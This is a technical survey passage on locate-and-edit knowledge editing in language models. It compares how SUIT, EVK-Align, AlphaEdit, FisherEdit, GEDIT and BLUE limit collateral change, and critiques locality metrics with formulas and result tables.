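The limit to two directions that raised AlphaEdit's specificity from 31.0% to 44.6% is half of a method called SUIT. Park and colleagues designed it on the assumption that a hidden state is a sum of separate features, each with its own direction. An edit should then need only the features that determine the answer. SUIT searches for two directions of length 1, $w_1$ for the new answer and $w_2$ for the old one, and exchanges the amounts of each in the hidden state $h$. Their formula simplifies to

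$$h^* = h + (h^\top w_2 - h^\top w_1)(w_1 - w_2)$$

If $h$ has 5 units along the old answer's direction and 1 along the new one's, the edited state has 1 and 5. This swap preserves the length of $h$ if the two directions are at right angles, which a penalty in the search encourages. SUIT therefore avoids abnormally long targets without a norm cap. The roles of $w_1$ and $w_2$ are not fully separate, because $w_1$ also suppresses the old answer and $w_2$ also promotes the new one.

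The other half of SUIT restricts the key. Park and colleagues collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and found the directions that these keys have most in common. They then removed those directions from the key of each edited subject:

$$k' = k - UU^\top k$$

The columns of $U$ are the shared directions. For Llama 3, the researchers removed enough of them to account for 40% of the keys' total squared length. Removing too many weakens the edit, because some of what subjects share is also needed to recall the new fact.

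Restricting the key does most to protect other subjects. In Llama 3, restricting only the key raised specificity to 74.7% but lowered paraphrase scores from AlphaEdit's 88.7% to 77.9%. Restricting the value as well brought paraphrase scores up to 90.3%, with specificity at 74.2%. The limit on the value therefore mainly restores edit success in the full method, although it lowers paraphrase scores when used alone. The experiment doesn't show why the two limits interact this way.

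A measurement of leakage, the unwanted change in values on questions about other subjects, supports the restriction on keys. At the first edited layer, the shared part of the key accounted for 81% of the squared size of this change with AlphaEdit, 68% with MEMIT and 2% with SUIT. MEMIT's covariance term is supposed to reduce changes along common directions, but at 68%, this protection seems far from complete.

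### Noise around the edited fact

Every limit so far depends on the prompts chosen for the search or the test, so drift on other prompts could go unnoticed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to cover a wider range of inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens before the first layer. They call the resulting inputs embedding-virtualized knowledge. The noise can affect the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens or the whole prompt, and its strength controls how far the input moves from the original fact.

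Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, runs each noisy input through the model before and after editing and compares the hidden states at the last token by cosine similarity, where 100% means no change in direction. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the similarity was 67.7% in GPT-2 XL, 83.3% in Llama 3 8B and 87.1% in GPT-J, although efficacy on CounterFact was at least 98.6% in all three.

These figures include intended effects of the edit as well as drift. A slightly noisy version of "The Space Needle is in downtown" is still close to the edited prompt, so a successful edit should change the model's response to it, as it should for a paraphrase. The benchmark counts this change as instability. Noisy embeddings also may not correspond to any real text, so some of the measured change may never affect a user.

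Liu and colleagues built a constraint, EVK-Align, on the same idea. While searching for the target value, it adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(\cdot\mid\hat x_i)\,\|\,P_z(\cdot\mid\hat x_i)\right)$$

where each $\hat x_i$ is a noisy copy of the edit prompt. It resembles ROME's penalty on essence drift, with noisy copies in place of "The Space Needle is a". To save time, it compares only the 10 most probable words early in the search and the 50 most probable later. The main experiments used a single noisy copy per edit.

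Adding the constraint to AlphaEdit in Llama 3 raised specificity from 77.2% to 80.0% and lowered paraphrase scores from 91.8% to 90.4%. Similarity on EVK-Bench rose by only 1.1 points, even though the constraint uses the same kind of input as the benchmark. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 raised specificity by 2.1 points but lowered efficacy by 1.2 points and paraphrase scores by about 1 point. Some trade-off is unavoidable because the search has to change the answer to a prompt while preserving the answers to slightly altered copies of it.

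### What each limit holds fixed

The limits act at different points in the model's computation, so each still allows some kinds of drift.

| Limit | What it holds fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Nothing specific, but the search ends sooner | Any property of the subject, usually by less |
| SADR | How much weight certain attention heads give to the subject | The information that attention copies from the subject |
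| CoRE | The spread of hidden states across prefixes | Anything that changes equally after every prefix |
| Causal Path Alignment | The path, through a chosen hidden state at the relation's last token | The vector's effect on other questions |
| SUIT, value part | Every part of the hidden state outside two directions | Other properties that depend on those two directions |
| EVK-Align | The output distribution on noisy copies of the prompt | Internal changes that leave those predictions alone |

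All six depend on the edit prompt, with either prefixes or noise. None of their searches includes a question about the Space Needle's height or builder, so they protect these facts only indirectly, if at all. JNO addresses such facts directly with lists of facts to preserve, but someone has to supply the lists.

None of the papers that introduced these limits tests all of them together. The comparison of Causal Path Alignment with Learn the Inference and RETS comes closest, but it tests them as alternatives, not in combination. Park and colleagues tested SUIT on CHED, where it did better than their baselines, but those baselines did not include CoRE.

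The 16-point gain from SADR and the 31-point gain from Causal Path Alignment do not show which limit works better, because the two papers used different sets of facts. For questions about the edited subject's other relations after a ROME edit to GPT-J, Wang and colleagues report a score of 11.9%, while the Causal Path Alignment paper reports 52.8%. A proper comparison would test both limits on the same set of facts.

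The gains may also overlap, because a smaller residual could reduce excess attention to the subject even without an attention penalty, and would probably also reduce the differences between prefixes. A useful joint experiment would start with a low learning rate and early stopping, then add the other limits one at a time, using the same model and questions throughout.

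## Protecting other stored values when the weights are written

Suppose the search finds a target value for the Space Needle that moves the tower to Paris and changes nothing else about it. Writing that value into the model can still do harm, because the edit also adds part of the residual to the value of every subject whose key overlaps with the tower's. Locate-and-edit methods therefore put a second constraint on the weight change itself.

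### The preservation term and its weight

In practice, MEMIT's preservation term is an average over $n$ sampled keys:

$$\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

Each $\Delta k_j$ is the leakage onto one sampled key, so the term penalises leakage directly.

For a single edit, the effect of the weight $\lambda$ has an exact formula. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that the value for the edited key changes by

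$$\Delta k_* = \frac{E}{1+E}\,r, \qquad E = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}{\lambda}$$

They call $E$ the edit's editability. If $\lambda$ is very small, $E$ is very large and the update writes almost the whole residual, as ROME does. If $\lambda$ is very large, $E$ is close to zero and almost nothing leaks, but the model still places the tower in Seattle. Between these extremes, how much a stronger penalty reduces the written share depends on the edit. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers the share from 90% to 82% if $E$ starts at 9, and from 50% to 33% if $E$ starts at 1.

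The same algebra gives the leakage onto any other key:

$$\Delta k_j = \frac{E}{1+E}\cdot\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\;r$$

The second fraction is the leakage fraction from ROME, which doesn't contain $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore shrinks the intended change and the leakage by the same proportion, making a single edit weaker but no more selective.

In a batch, $\lambda$ also affects the direction of the update. A larger $\lambda$ lets the method miss some targets slightly, which avoids the large weights that nearly identical keys with different targets would otherwise require.

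### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

To avoid trading one error against the other, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) drops the preservation term and restricts the directions in which the update can act.

Suppose that none of the sampled keys has any component along some direction. A weight change that responds only to that direction cannot alter the value of any sampled key. The set of all such directions is the null space of the sampled keys, and AlphaEdit finds it in three steps:

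1. Collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of a matrix $K_0$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the sampled keys use it.
3. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, as the columns of $\hat U$, and form the projection matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$.

Multiplying a key by $P$ removes every component that the sampled keys use, so $PK_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit then replaces the update $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$, which gives

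$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If the null space were exact, no update of any size would change the sampled values. This guarantee covers only the sample, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Their study otherwise confirmed AlphaEdit's main editing scores on its three original models.

The remaining objective fits the new facts, protects earlier edits and penalises the size of the update with a weight $\rho$. For a first, single edit the solution is

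$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,(Pk_*)^\top}{\rho + k_*^\top Pk_*}$$

The edit works only through $Pk_*$, the part of its key that lies in permitted directions. If that part is small, the edit writes little of the residual. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies this as a limit on efficacy.

### Why the null space is approximate

Taken together, real keys have at least a small component in every direction. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, so its exact null space contains only the zero vector and would permit no edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. This makes $PK_0$ small but not zero, so each edit slightly changes the values retrieved by the sampled keys.

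The earlier two-entry example shows what the approximation can cost. Its covariance has eigenvalue 3 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. Suppose the threshold is 2, so that the projection treats the second direction as unused. Without a size penalty, an edit to the key $(1,0)$ then gives these squared errors:

| | ROME's update | Projected update |
|---|---|---|
| Common stored keys | 2.5 | 0 |
| Rare stored keys | 22.5 | 40 |
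| Average | 7.5 | 10 |

The projection fully protects the common keys but protects the rare ones less well than before. Its average change to the stored values cannot be lower than ROME's here, because ROME's update minimises that average. The example exaggerates the problem, because the directions that AlphaEdit treats as unused have much smaller eigenvalues, relative to the largest ones, than those in the example.

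BetaEdit restores the missing protection by adding $\lambda\|\Delta PK_0\|^2$ to the objective. The update still stays within the permitted directions, but the new term penalizes leakage there. The term was added after AlphaEdit's leakage was found to grow with repeated edits and often exceed MEMIT's.

### What AlphaEdit's hidden-state plots show

Fang and colleagues recorded hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts, made 2,000 edits and recorded them again. They plotted both sets with t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The two sets of points nearly coincided after AlphaEdit but had visibly shifted after the other methods.

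The plots are reasonable evidence that AlphaEdit avoids a large overall shift. They are weaker evidence about individual facts, because t-SNE distorts distances and points can swap positions within a cloud without changing its shape. The plots also compare whole methods, so they can't show that the projection is responsible.

Later measurements suggest that it mostly isn't. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that $P$ had a rank between 14,293 and 14,326 in five layers whose keys have 14,336 entries. AlphaEdit therefore blocks only 10 to 43 directions and permits at least 99.7% of them. (An appendix to the same paper reads the ranks the other way round, as if only 10 to 43 directions were open to edits.)

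A few heavily used directions could still matter a lot. But in *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that efficacy, generalisation and specificity hardly changed in Llama 3 8B when they switched off the projection and kept the size penalty. Performance collapsed when they reduced the size penalty to almost nothing.

If $P$ is almost the identity matrix, AlphaEdit's single-edit update is close to $r\,k_*^\top/(\rho + \|k_*\|^2)$. This is the update without the covariance correction, plus a limit on its size. The result is consistent with *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, whose method also dropped the covariance and lost little specificity.

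### FisherEdit: protecting the weights that matter most

A plain size penalty treats all weights alike, although changing some of them affects the model's predictions far more than changing others. FisherEdit drops the projection and gives each weight its own penalty:

$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2 + \rho\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

$K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ their residuals and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. To estimate the importance $F_{ij}$ of each weight, Yang and colleagues run 1,000 questions from the MMLU knowledge test through the unedited model. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight for each question, then average the squared gradients. These averages estimate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a small update $\Delta$, half of $\sum F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2$ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions,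 if one ignores interactions between weights.

Suppose two weights must together add 1 to an output, for a key whose two entries are both 1. With a uniform penalty, each weight would change by 0.5. If the penalty is scaled by importance, and the weights have importances of 4 and 1, the first changes by 0.2 and the second by 0.8.

Unlike MEMIT's penalty, FisherEdit's accounts for how much the model's predictions depend on each output entry. For one token, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $g_ik_j$, where $k_j$ here denotes entry $j$ of the key and $g_i$ is the loss's sensitivity to output entry $i$. A weight is therefore important if its key entry is often active and the model's predictions depend on its output entry. MEMIT's covariance covers only the key entries, but it includes how they vary together, which the Fisher penalty ignores.

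Because the importances differ from row to row, each row $\delta_i$ of the update needs its own solution:

$$\delta_i = R_iK_1^\top\left(K_1K_1^\top + K_pK_p^\top + \rho D_i\right)^{-1}$$

$R_i$ is row $i$ of the residuals, and $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of that row's importances. With a standard identity, each matrix to be inverted has only as many rows as there are edited keys. Preparation took about 18 minutes, compared with nearly 11 hours for computing AlphaEdit's covariance and projection.

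The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits in batches of 100.

| CounterFact, % | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| FisherEdit with equal importances | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |

Replacing only the top 1% of importances with the layer's median removed about half of the specificity gained over equal importances, so much of the gain comes from the largest values. FisherEdit's specificity advantage over AlphaEdit may depend on the order of the edits. Across three shuffled orders, average specificity was 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit, though FisherEdit led by 2.5 points on paraphrases.

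Yang and colleagues also measured internal drift directly. They edited Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on EVOKE, the overfitting benchmark, and calculated how far each edit moved the last token's hidden state on the edit prompt and on ten neighbourhood prompts. At layer 4, the first edited layer, FisherEdit moved these states clearly less than AlphaEdit did. At layer 8, the last edited layer, the difference was smaller but still visible. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to changes that layer 8 receives from the layers before it.

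At layer 4, nothing before the MLP has changed, so the last token's state can move only if the edited matrix returns a different value for that token's own key. Such movement is leakage even on the edit prompt, unless the prompt ends with the subject. By layer 8, attention has been able to carry the subject's new value to the last token, so movement on the edit prompt includes some of the intended effect. The reduction in drift had only a small effect on answers, with specificity on EVOKE at 71.1% for FisherEdit and 70.1% for AlphaEdit.

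### Adapting the protection to each edit

GEDIT, the method from the geometry-aware paper by Liu and colleagues, keeps the idea of blocked directions but chooses them differently. It models a key as

$$k = b + Uz + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the average key, the columns of $U$ are the directions in which keys vary most, $z$ is a random set of amounts along them and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise in each entry. Under this model, the average squared leakage splits into two parts:

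$$\mathbb E_k\|\Delta k\|^2 = \|\Delta U\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Delta(bb^\top + D)\Delta^\top\right)$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. GEDIT allows no change along $U$, which Liu and colleagues call the core knowledge subspace, and penalises the second part with a weight $\lambda$. Unlike AlphaEdit, it therefore still penalises leakage in the directions it leaves open.

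The core includes enough directions to account for a chosen share of the keys' variance, such as 85%. This rule adjusts to the scale of a model's keys, unlike AlphaEdit's fixed threshold, but the share still needs tuning. In GPT-J, efficacy on CounterFact was about ten points higher at 90% than at 85% or 95%.

GEDIT also adjusts $\lambda$ for each edit. An edit has high editability if its key lies mostly in directions that other keys seldom use. When Liu and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 15,000, edits with low editability often failed but did little damage, while those with high editability usually succeeded and did more. The setting was too strong for Llama 3 and too weak for GPT-J. GEDIT instead chooses a target editability $c$ and solves for $\lambda$. In MEMIT's terms, this means

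$$\lambda = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}{c}$$

GEDIT uses the equivalent formula restricted to directions outside the core. With $c = 2$, every single edit writes two-thirds of its residual. The penalty is stronger than before for easy edits and weaker for hard ones.

The adaptive rule evens out success across edits, but not the damage to other stored values. The leakage fraction has $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ in its denominator, which is small for a hard edit, so a hard edit tends to leak more for the same written share. The adaptive rule allows this extra leakage to make the edit succeed. The formula also applies to one edit at a time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that facts in a batch can interfere with each other.

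They tested each part by adding it to existing methods and making 10,000 successive single edits to GPT-J. The adaptive rule raised efficacy from 26.7% to 78.1% for HSE, a method that also protects earlier edits, but only from 83.7% to 84.1% for AlphaEdit. Blocking the core subspace raised HSE's specificity from 2.4% to 4.7%. The full method reached 6.1%, compared with 14.3% in the unedited model. These scores are low because the right answer has to be the model's top prediction.

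At some stages, GEDIT caused more total leakage over the sampled keys than HSE but still had better specificity. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the protected core. If they are right, leakage does more harm in some directions than in others, so the total that MEMIT's preservation term minimises is an imperfect measure of the harm.

### The error from spreading a residual over layers

MEMIT and AlphaEdit introduce a separate source of error by giving each edited layer a fraction of the residual. In Llama 3 8B, layer 4 gets one-fifth of a vector optimized for layer 8. A vector that produces "Paris" at layer 8 may do something else at layer 4, where four more MLPs and attention blocks will process it. Any part of the vector that doesn't help the edit still changes the outputs for other keys.

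Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, inserted these fractions into one layer at a time for 200 CounterFact edits and measured how much the new answer's probability rose. In all three models they tried, it rose by nearly 1 at the last layer but by less than 0.1 at the first. Residuals calculated separately for each layer raised it by nearly 1 at every layer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because MEMIT does not rely on the first layer's fraction alone to complete the edit.

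They also derive an upper bound on the error in the weights. One part of the bound grows with $(L-l)\|R^L\|$, where $L$ is the last edited layer, $l$ is the layer in question and $R^L$ is the residual at $L$. The same derivation supports replacing $L-l$ with the smaller factor $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$, which never exceeds 1, so the bound overstates how fast this part can grow with distance from layer $L$.

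The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who stopped spreading one residual across the layers and instead calculated a new one at each layer in turn, after updating the layers before it. In Llama 3, the search took 25 steps at layer 4, about 11 at layer 5, fewer than one on average at layer 6 and none after that, so two layers were enough to complete the edit. Their remedy, Boundary Layer Update (BLUE), edits only the first and last of the usual layers and calculates a separate residual for each. The table shows scores without and with BLUE after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

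| CounterFact, % | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 94.1 | 51.6 → 83.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 → 99.9 | 94.2 → 97.3 | 67.9 → 75.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 → 99.7 | 95.5 → 96.9 | 63.6 → 74.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 → 99.8 | 96.4 → 97.1 | 75.5 → 75.2 |

Across four methods, three models and two datasets, BLUE improved 86 of 96 scores, by 35.59% on average. That average is a poor measure of the typical gain, because some of the original methods had collapsed. The researchers copied the scores without BLUE from the AlphaEdit paper instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in setup could explain part of the improvement.

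MEMIT with BLUE scored 83.8% on preserving neighbouring facts in Llama 3, compared with 75.2% for AlphaEdit. Much of the damage that AlphaEdit's designers blamed on the preservation term may therefore have come from the spreading. BLUE also reduced the shift of hidden states in t-SNE plots, but these plots have the same weaknesses as AlphaEdit's.

### Are least-squares edits as local as they seem?

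Gu and colleagues, who measured the rank of AlphaEdit's projection, presented a broader test of least-squares editing at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026. In their opening example, an edit changes the team that a model associates with the basketball player Klay Thompson. The edited model then generates the claim that Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still gets a perfect locality score because the usual test checks only the start of the answer.

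An edit can preserve the value for a protected key that is not parallel to the edited key. For example, an update that responds only to $(1,-1)$ can change the value for $(1,0)$ and leave the value for $(1,1)$ exactly as it was. Gu and colleagues' claim that preservation requires the protected keys to be parallel to the edited one, which they use to argue that interference with other stored values is unavoidable, is therefore too strong. Some leakage is still unavoidable, but this is because a large sample of real keys uses every direction.

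Two of their experiments changed ROME's search. Removing the KL penalty on essence drift had almost no effect on ZsRE, where locality fell from 98.39% to 98.28%. But the locality questions were about unrelated inputs, so they barely test whether the penalty protects the edited subject. The second experiment added a penalty on interference with five protected entities, and the search failed to finish within 1,000 steps when the penalty's weight exceeded 0.05. They see this as a basic conflict between editing and preservation. However, ROME's search controls only the residual, while the key determines which entities receive the leakage. A penalty in the search can therefore reduce leakage onto a given key only by shrinking the residual, which also weakens the edit. Constraints on the weight update can reduce leakage in more ways.

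Their main test measures how unstable the model's answers are. For each edited fact, they wrote six paraphrases of the question and sampled five answers to each. They converted the answers to vectors and measured the spread within each paraphrase and between paraphrases. After single edits with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the combined spread grew by 12% to 86%, depending on the model and dataset. Human ratings of answers to 20 edited questions and their neighbours fell, even though AlphaEdit scored above 96% on both edit success and locality.

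This is good evidence that standard scores miss some failures, but it doesn't separate leakage from other causes. The spread also grew by 16% to 79% with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so at least some of the instability must come from the conflict between a new fact and what the model already knows.

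## How edit success trades against collateral change

Efficacy and generalisation trade off against preserving the model's behaviour elsewhere. With a larger residual, the model gives the new answer more reliably to reworded questions, but the edit also causes larger changes to the values stored for other keys.

Some methods edit more strongly than others, which improves generalisation but worsens preservation. A method can also be more efficient than another, meaning that it does at least as well on both edit success and preservation, and better on at least one. Telling whether two methods differ in strength or efficiency requires a preservation score that changes when the model's behaviour changes, but the usual scores often stay the same.

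### What the usual scores detect

*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) describes the standard neighbourhood score as the percentage of neighbouring facts that remain unchanged after an edit. The usual calculation on CounterFact checks much less, because it compares the old and new objects and ignores all other words.

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) argued that comparing only the original and edited answers can miss collateral change. In one of their examples, an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely, which a comparison between "Paris" and "Rome" cannot detect. They proposed measuring the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on neighbourhood prompts. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME and MEMIT had almost the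 same neighbourhood score (76% and 77%), but ROME's divergence was about five times MEMIT's.

When they also put the edited fact in front of each test prompt, MEMIT's neighbourhood score in GPT-J fell from 82% to 40%. The unedited model's score fell too, from 83% to 63%, so the longer prompt accounts for part of the drop. Wang and colleagues later traced much of this kind of failure to excess attention to the subject.

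### Three objections to fixed answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, make a broader case against scoring preservation with answers from a dataset. They examine three such scores:

- *Exact match* requires the model to write the dataset's answer word for word.
- The *comparison score* is the usual CounterFact test of the old answer against the new one.
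- *Token match* is the usual one for ZsRE. The evaluator feeds the model the correct answer and counts how many of its tokens the model would have predicted from the tokens before them.

They first object that the dataset's answer often differs from the model's, even before any edit. They put 2,000 ZsRE preservation questions to unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a language model judged that only 33% of the replies agreed with the dataset. Even on those replies, exact match gave a score of 0.5%, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "MIT" fails if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

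They also argue that some scores measure fluency instead of knowledge. After "Massachusetts", a model may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The ZsRE results support this well. Token match was 40.6% on questions where the model's own reply matched the dataset and 37.6% on those where it didn't, so the score hardly depends on whether the model has learned the answer. The evidence against the comparison score is weaker. On CounterFact, the unedited model ranked the right answer higher in 81.2% of the cases where its own reply didn't match the dataset, but it may have partly learned those facts.

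The remaining objection is that these scores mark each answer or token as right or wrong, although behaviour changes by degrees. Most methods score badly on exact match because it is so strict, but well on the comparison score because it is so lenient.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the dataset's answers and comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit. For a question $q$ that the edit should not affect, they take the probabilities of the next token after the question and compute

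$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid q)\right)$$

where $P$ is the original model's prediction and $\hat P$ is the edited model's. They treat this as a baseline and don't claim it as new. Their other measure, top-$k$ overlap, is the share of the original model's $k$ most likely tokens that are still among the edited model's top $k$:

$$\frac{|S_k(q)\cap \hat S_k(q)|}{k}$$

Here $S_k$ and $\hat S_k$ are the two sets of tokens. With $k=10$, each token that drops out of the set lowers the score by ten percentage points.

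An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a prompt asks for the location of another Seattle landmark, and only four words can follow it:

| Next word | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Portland | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Tacoma | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Paris | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The edited model now puts the landmark in Portland. It still passes the comparison test, because "Seattle" is more probable than "Paris". The KL divergence is

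$$0.80\log\frac{0.80}{0.30}+0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.55}+0+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0.58$$

Top-1 overlap is 0% because the most likely word has changed. Top-2 overlap is 100% because "Seattle" and "Portland" have only swapped places and the measure ignores order.

Unlike ROME's penalty on essence drift, this divergence puts the original prediction first, so it is fairly lenient towards new wrong answers.

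### Weakening MEMIT's preservation term

To test the measures, Liu and colleagues varied $\lambda$, which sets how heavily MEMIT penalises leakage and is usually 15,000. At each setting, they wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch and compared predictions on the neighbourhood prompts.

| $\lambda$ | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap, % | Top-10 overlap, % | Comparison score, % | Exact match, % |
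|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 21.3 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 89.7 | 22.2 |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 89.2 | 23.8 |
| 15,000 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 87.7 | 23.4 |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 87.2 | 23.1 |
| 150 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 87.1 | 23.0 |

Average leakage in the first edited layer grew about 2,900-fold from the strongest penalty to the weakest. At the weakest penalty, the most likely next token had changed on more than a quarter of the neighbourhood prompts, and the average divergence was about as large as in the Portland example. The comparison score had fallen by only 2.6 points, so a researcher who relied on it could easily conclude that the penalty hardly matters.

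The comparison score put the settings in almost the right order. Its rank correlation with leakage was 0.87, and it misordered only the unedited model and the most gently edited one. Its problem on this test is low sensitivity. The paper's criticism that existing scores correlate weakly with the strength of the penalty applies much better to exact match, which had a rank correlation of 0.20.

The sweep also casts some doubt on the objection about right-or-wrong scoring. Top-1 overlap is also binary on each prompt, yet it moved eight times as far as the comparison score. The more important difference is that top-1 overlap counts any change in the top token, while the comparison score changes only when the edited answer becomes more likely than the old one.

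Results in other models were less extreme. Over the same range of $\lambda$, the comparison score fell from 77.8% to 68.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 85.5% to 68.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

On ZsRE, the usual score, token match, rose in Llama 3 from 38.5% before editing to 43.4% with the usual $\lambda$, although the top prediction had changed on more than half of the unrelated questions. This is probably because thousands of edits with short answers train a chat model to answer briefly, which raises token match. KL divergence was also imperfect. In Qwen2.5, it fell slightly at the weakest penalty, from 5.02 to 4.76, while top-1 overlap continued to get worse.

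The sweep shows how much drift a weaker penalty allows. Its major limitation is that it leaves out efficacy and generalisation, so it does not show how much the edits improve.

### Ten methods compared

Liu and colleagues then ran ten editing methods on the same 2,000 facts. Eight are locate-and-edit methods. The other two are WISE, which stores edits in extra parameters, and RLEdit, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes. The table orders them by KL divergence.

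| CounterFact, Llama 3 | Efficacy, % | Generalisation, % | Comparison score, % | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 18.0 | 11.8 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 79.2 | 87.9 | 0.42 | 76.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 80.3 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| NAMET | 97.4 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| PRUNE | 97.5 | 80.2 | 87.8 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 0.54 | 74.4 |
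| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 92.3 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 51.5 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6 |

PMET scores 12 points higher than MEMIT on generalisation, but its KL divergence is 1.15, compared with 0.43 for MEMIT. WISE preserves nearly everything because it barely edits the model. Before editing, the model already scores 7.6% on efficacy and 10.5% on generalisation.

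The divergence added per point of generalisation varies widely between methods. EMMET scores 9.4 points higher than MEMIT on generalisation, with 0.11 more divergence. PMET scores 2.6 points higher than EMMET, with 0.61 more divergence, which is about twenty times as much per point. PMET's efficacy is also slightly lower than EMMET's.

EMMET also helps to fill the gap in the $\lambda$ sweep because, like ROME, it writes the full residual, which MEMIT approaches as $\lambda$ shrinks. Its results nearly match MEMIT's at $\lambda = 1{,}500$ on every measure of preservation. Reducing MEMIT's penalty tenfold would therefore probably have raised generalisation to around 90%, with a modest increase in drift. The same change would not have helped in Qwen2.5, where MEMIT already generalised to 98.4% of paraphrases and EMMET reached 97.9%, with a divergence of 1.39 compared with MEMIT's 1.03.

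On this test, AlphaEdit has lower efficacy, lower generalisation and more drift than MEMIT, and RLEdit does badly on every measure. These differences cannot come from choosing a different point on the same trade-off. AlphaEdit's result suggests that its approximate null space protects less than the penalty it replaced. The comparison score barely reflects this, with AlphaEdit only half a point behind MEMIT.

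The common practice of combining the scores further obscures collateral change. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* defines its overall score as the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and the neighbourhood score. Applied to this table, the formula gives MEMIT 87.9 and PMET 91.4, so PMET looks better even though its divergence is more than two and a half times MEMIT's.

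On ZsRE, PMET scores higher than MEMIT on token match, at 47.8% against 43.3%, and the unedited model scores 38.6%. But PMET kept the original top prediction on only 13.1% of unrelated questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

The ranking by efficiency depends on the model. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit generalised to 99.1% of paraphrases with a divergence of 0.98, better than EMMET on both measures (91.8% and 1.02). In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit was again worse than MEMIT. The comparison tests each method at only one setting, so it shows a single point on each trade-off curve, and a method that looks inefficient may only be badly tuned. It also uses one large batch, while AlphaEdit and PRUNE were aimed at sequential editing.

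Liu and colleagues also argue for their measures on the grounds that a method should rank similarly on different datasets. Between CounterFact and ZsRE, the rank correlation was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.75 for KL divergence, but −0.09 for the usual scores. The last figure is not quite fair, because it correlates the comparison score on one dataset with token match on the other.

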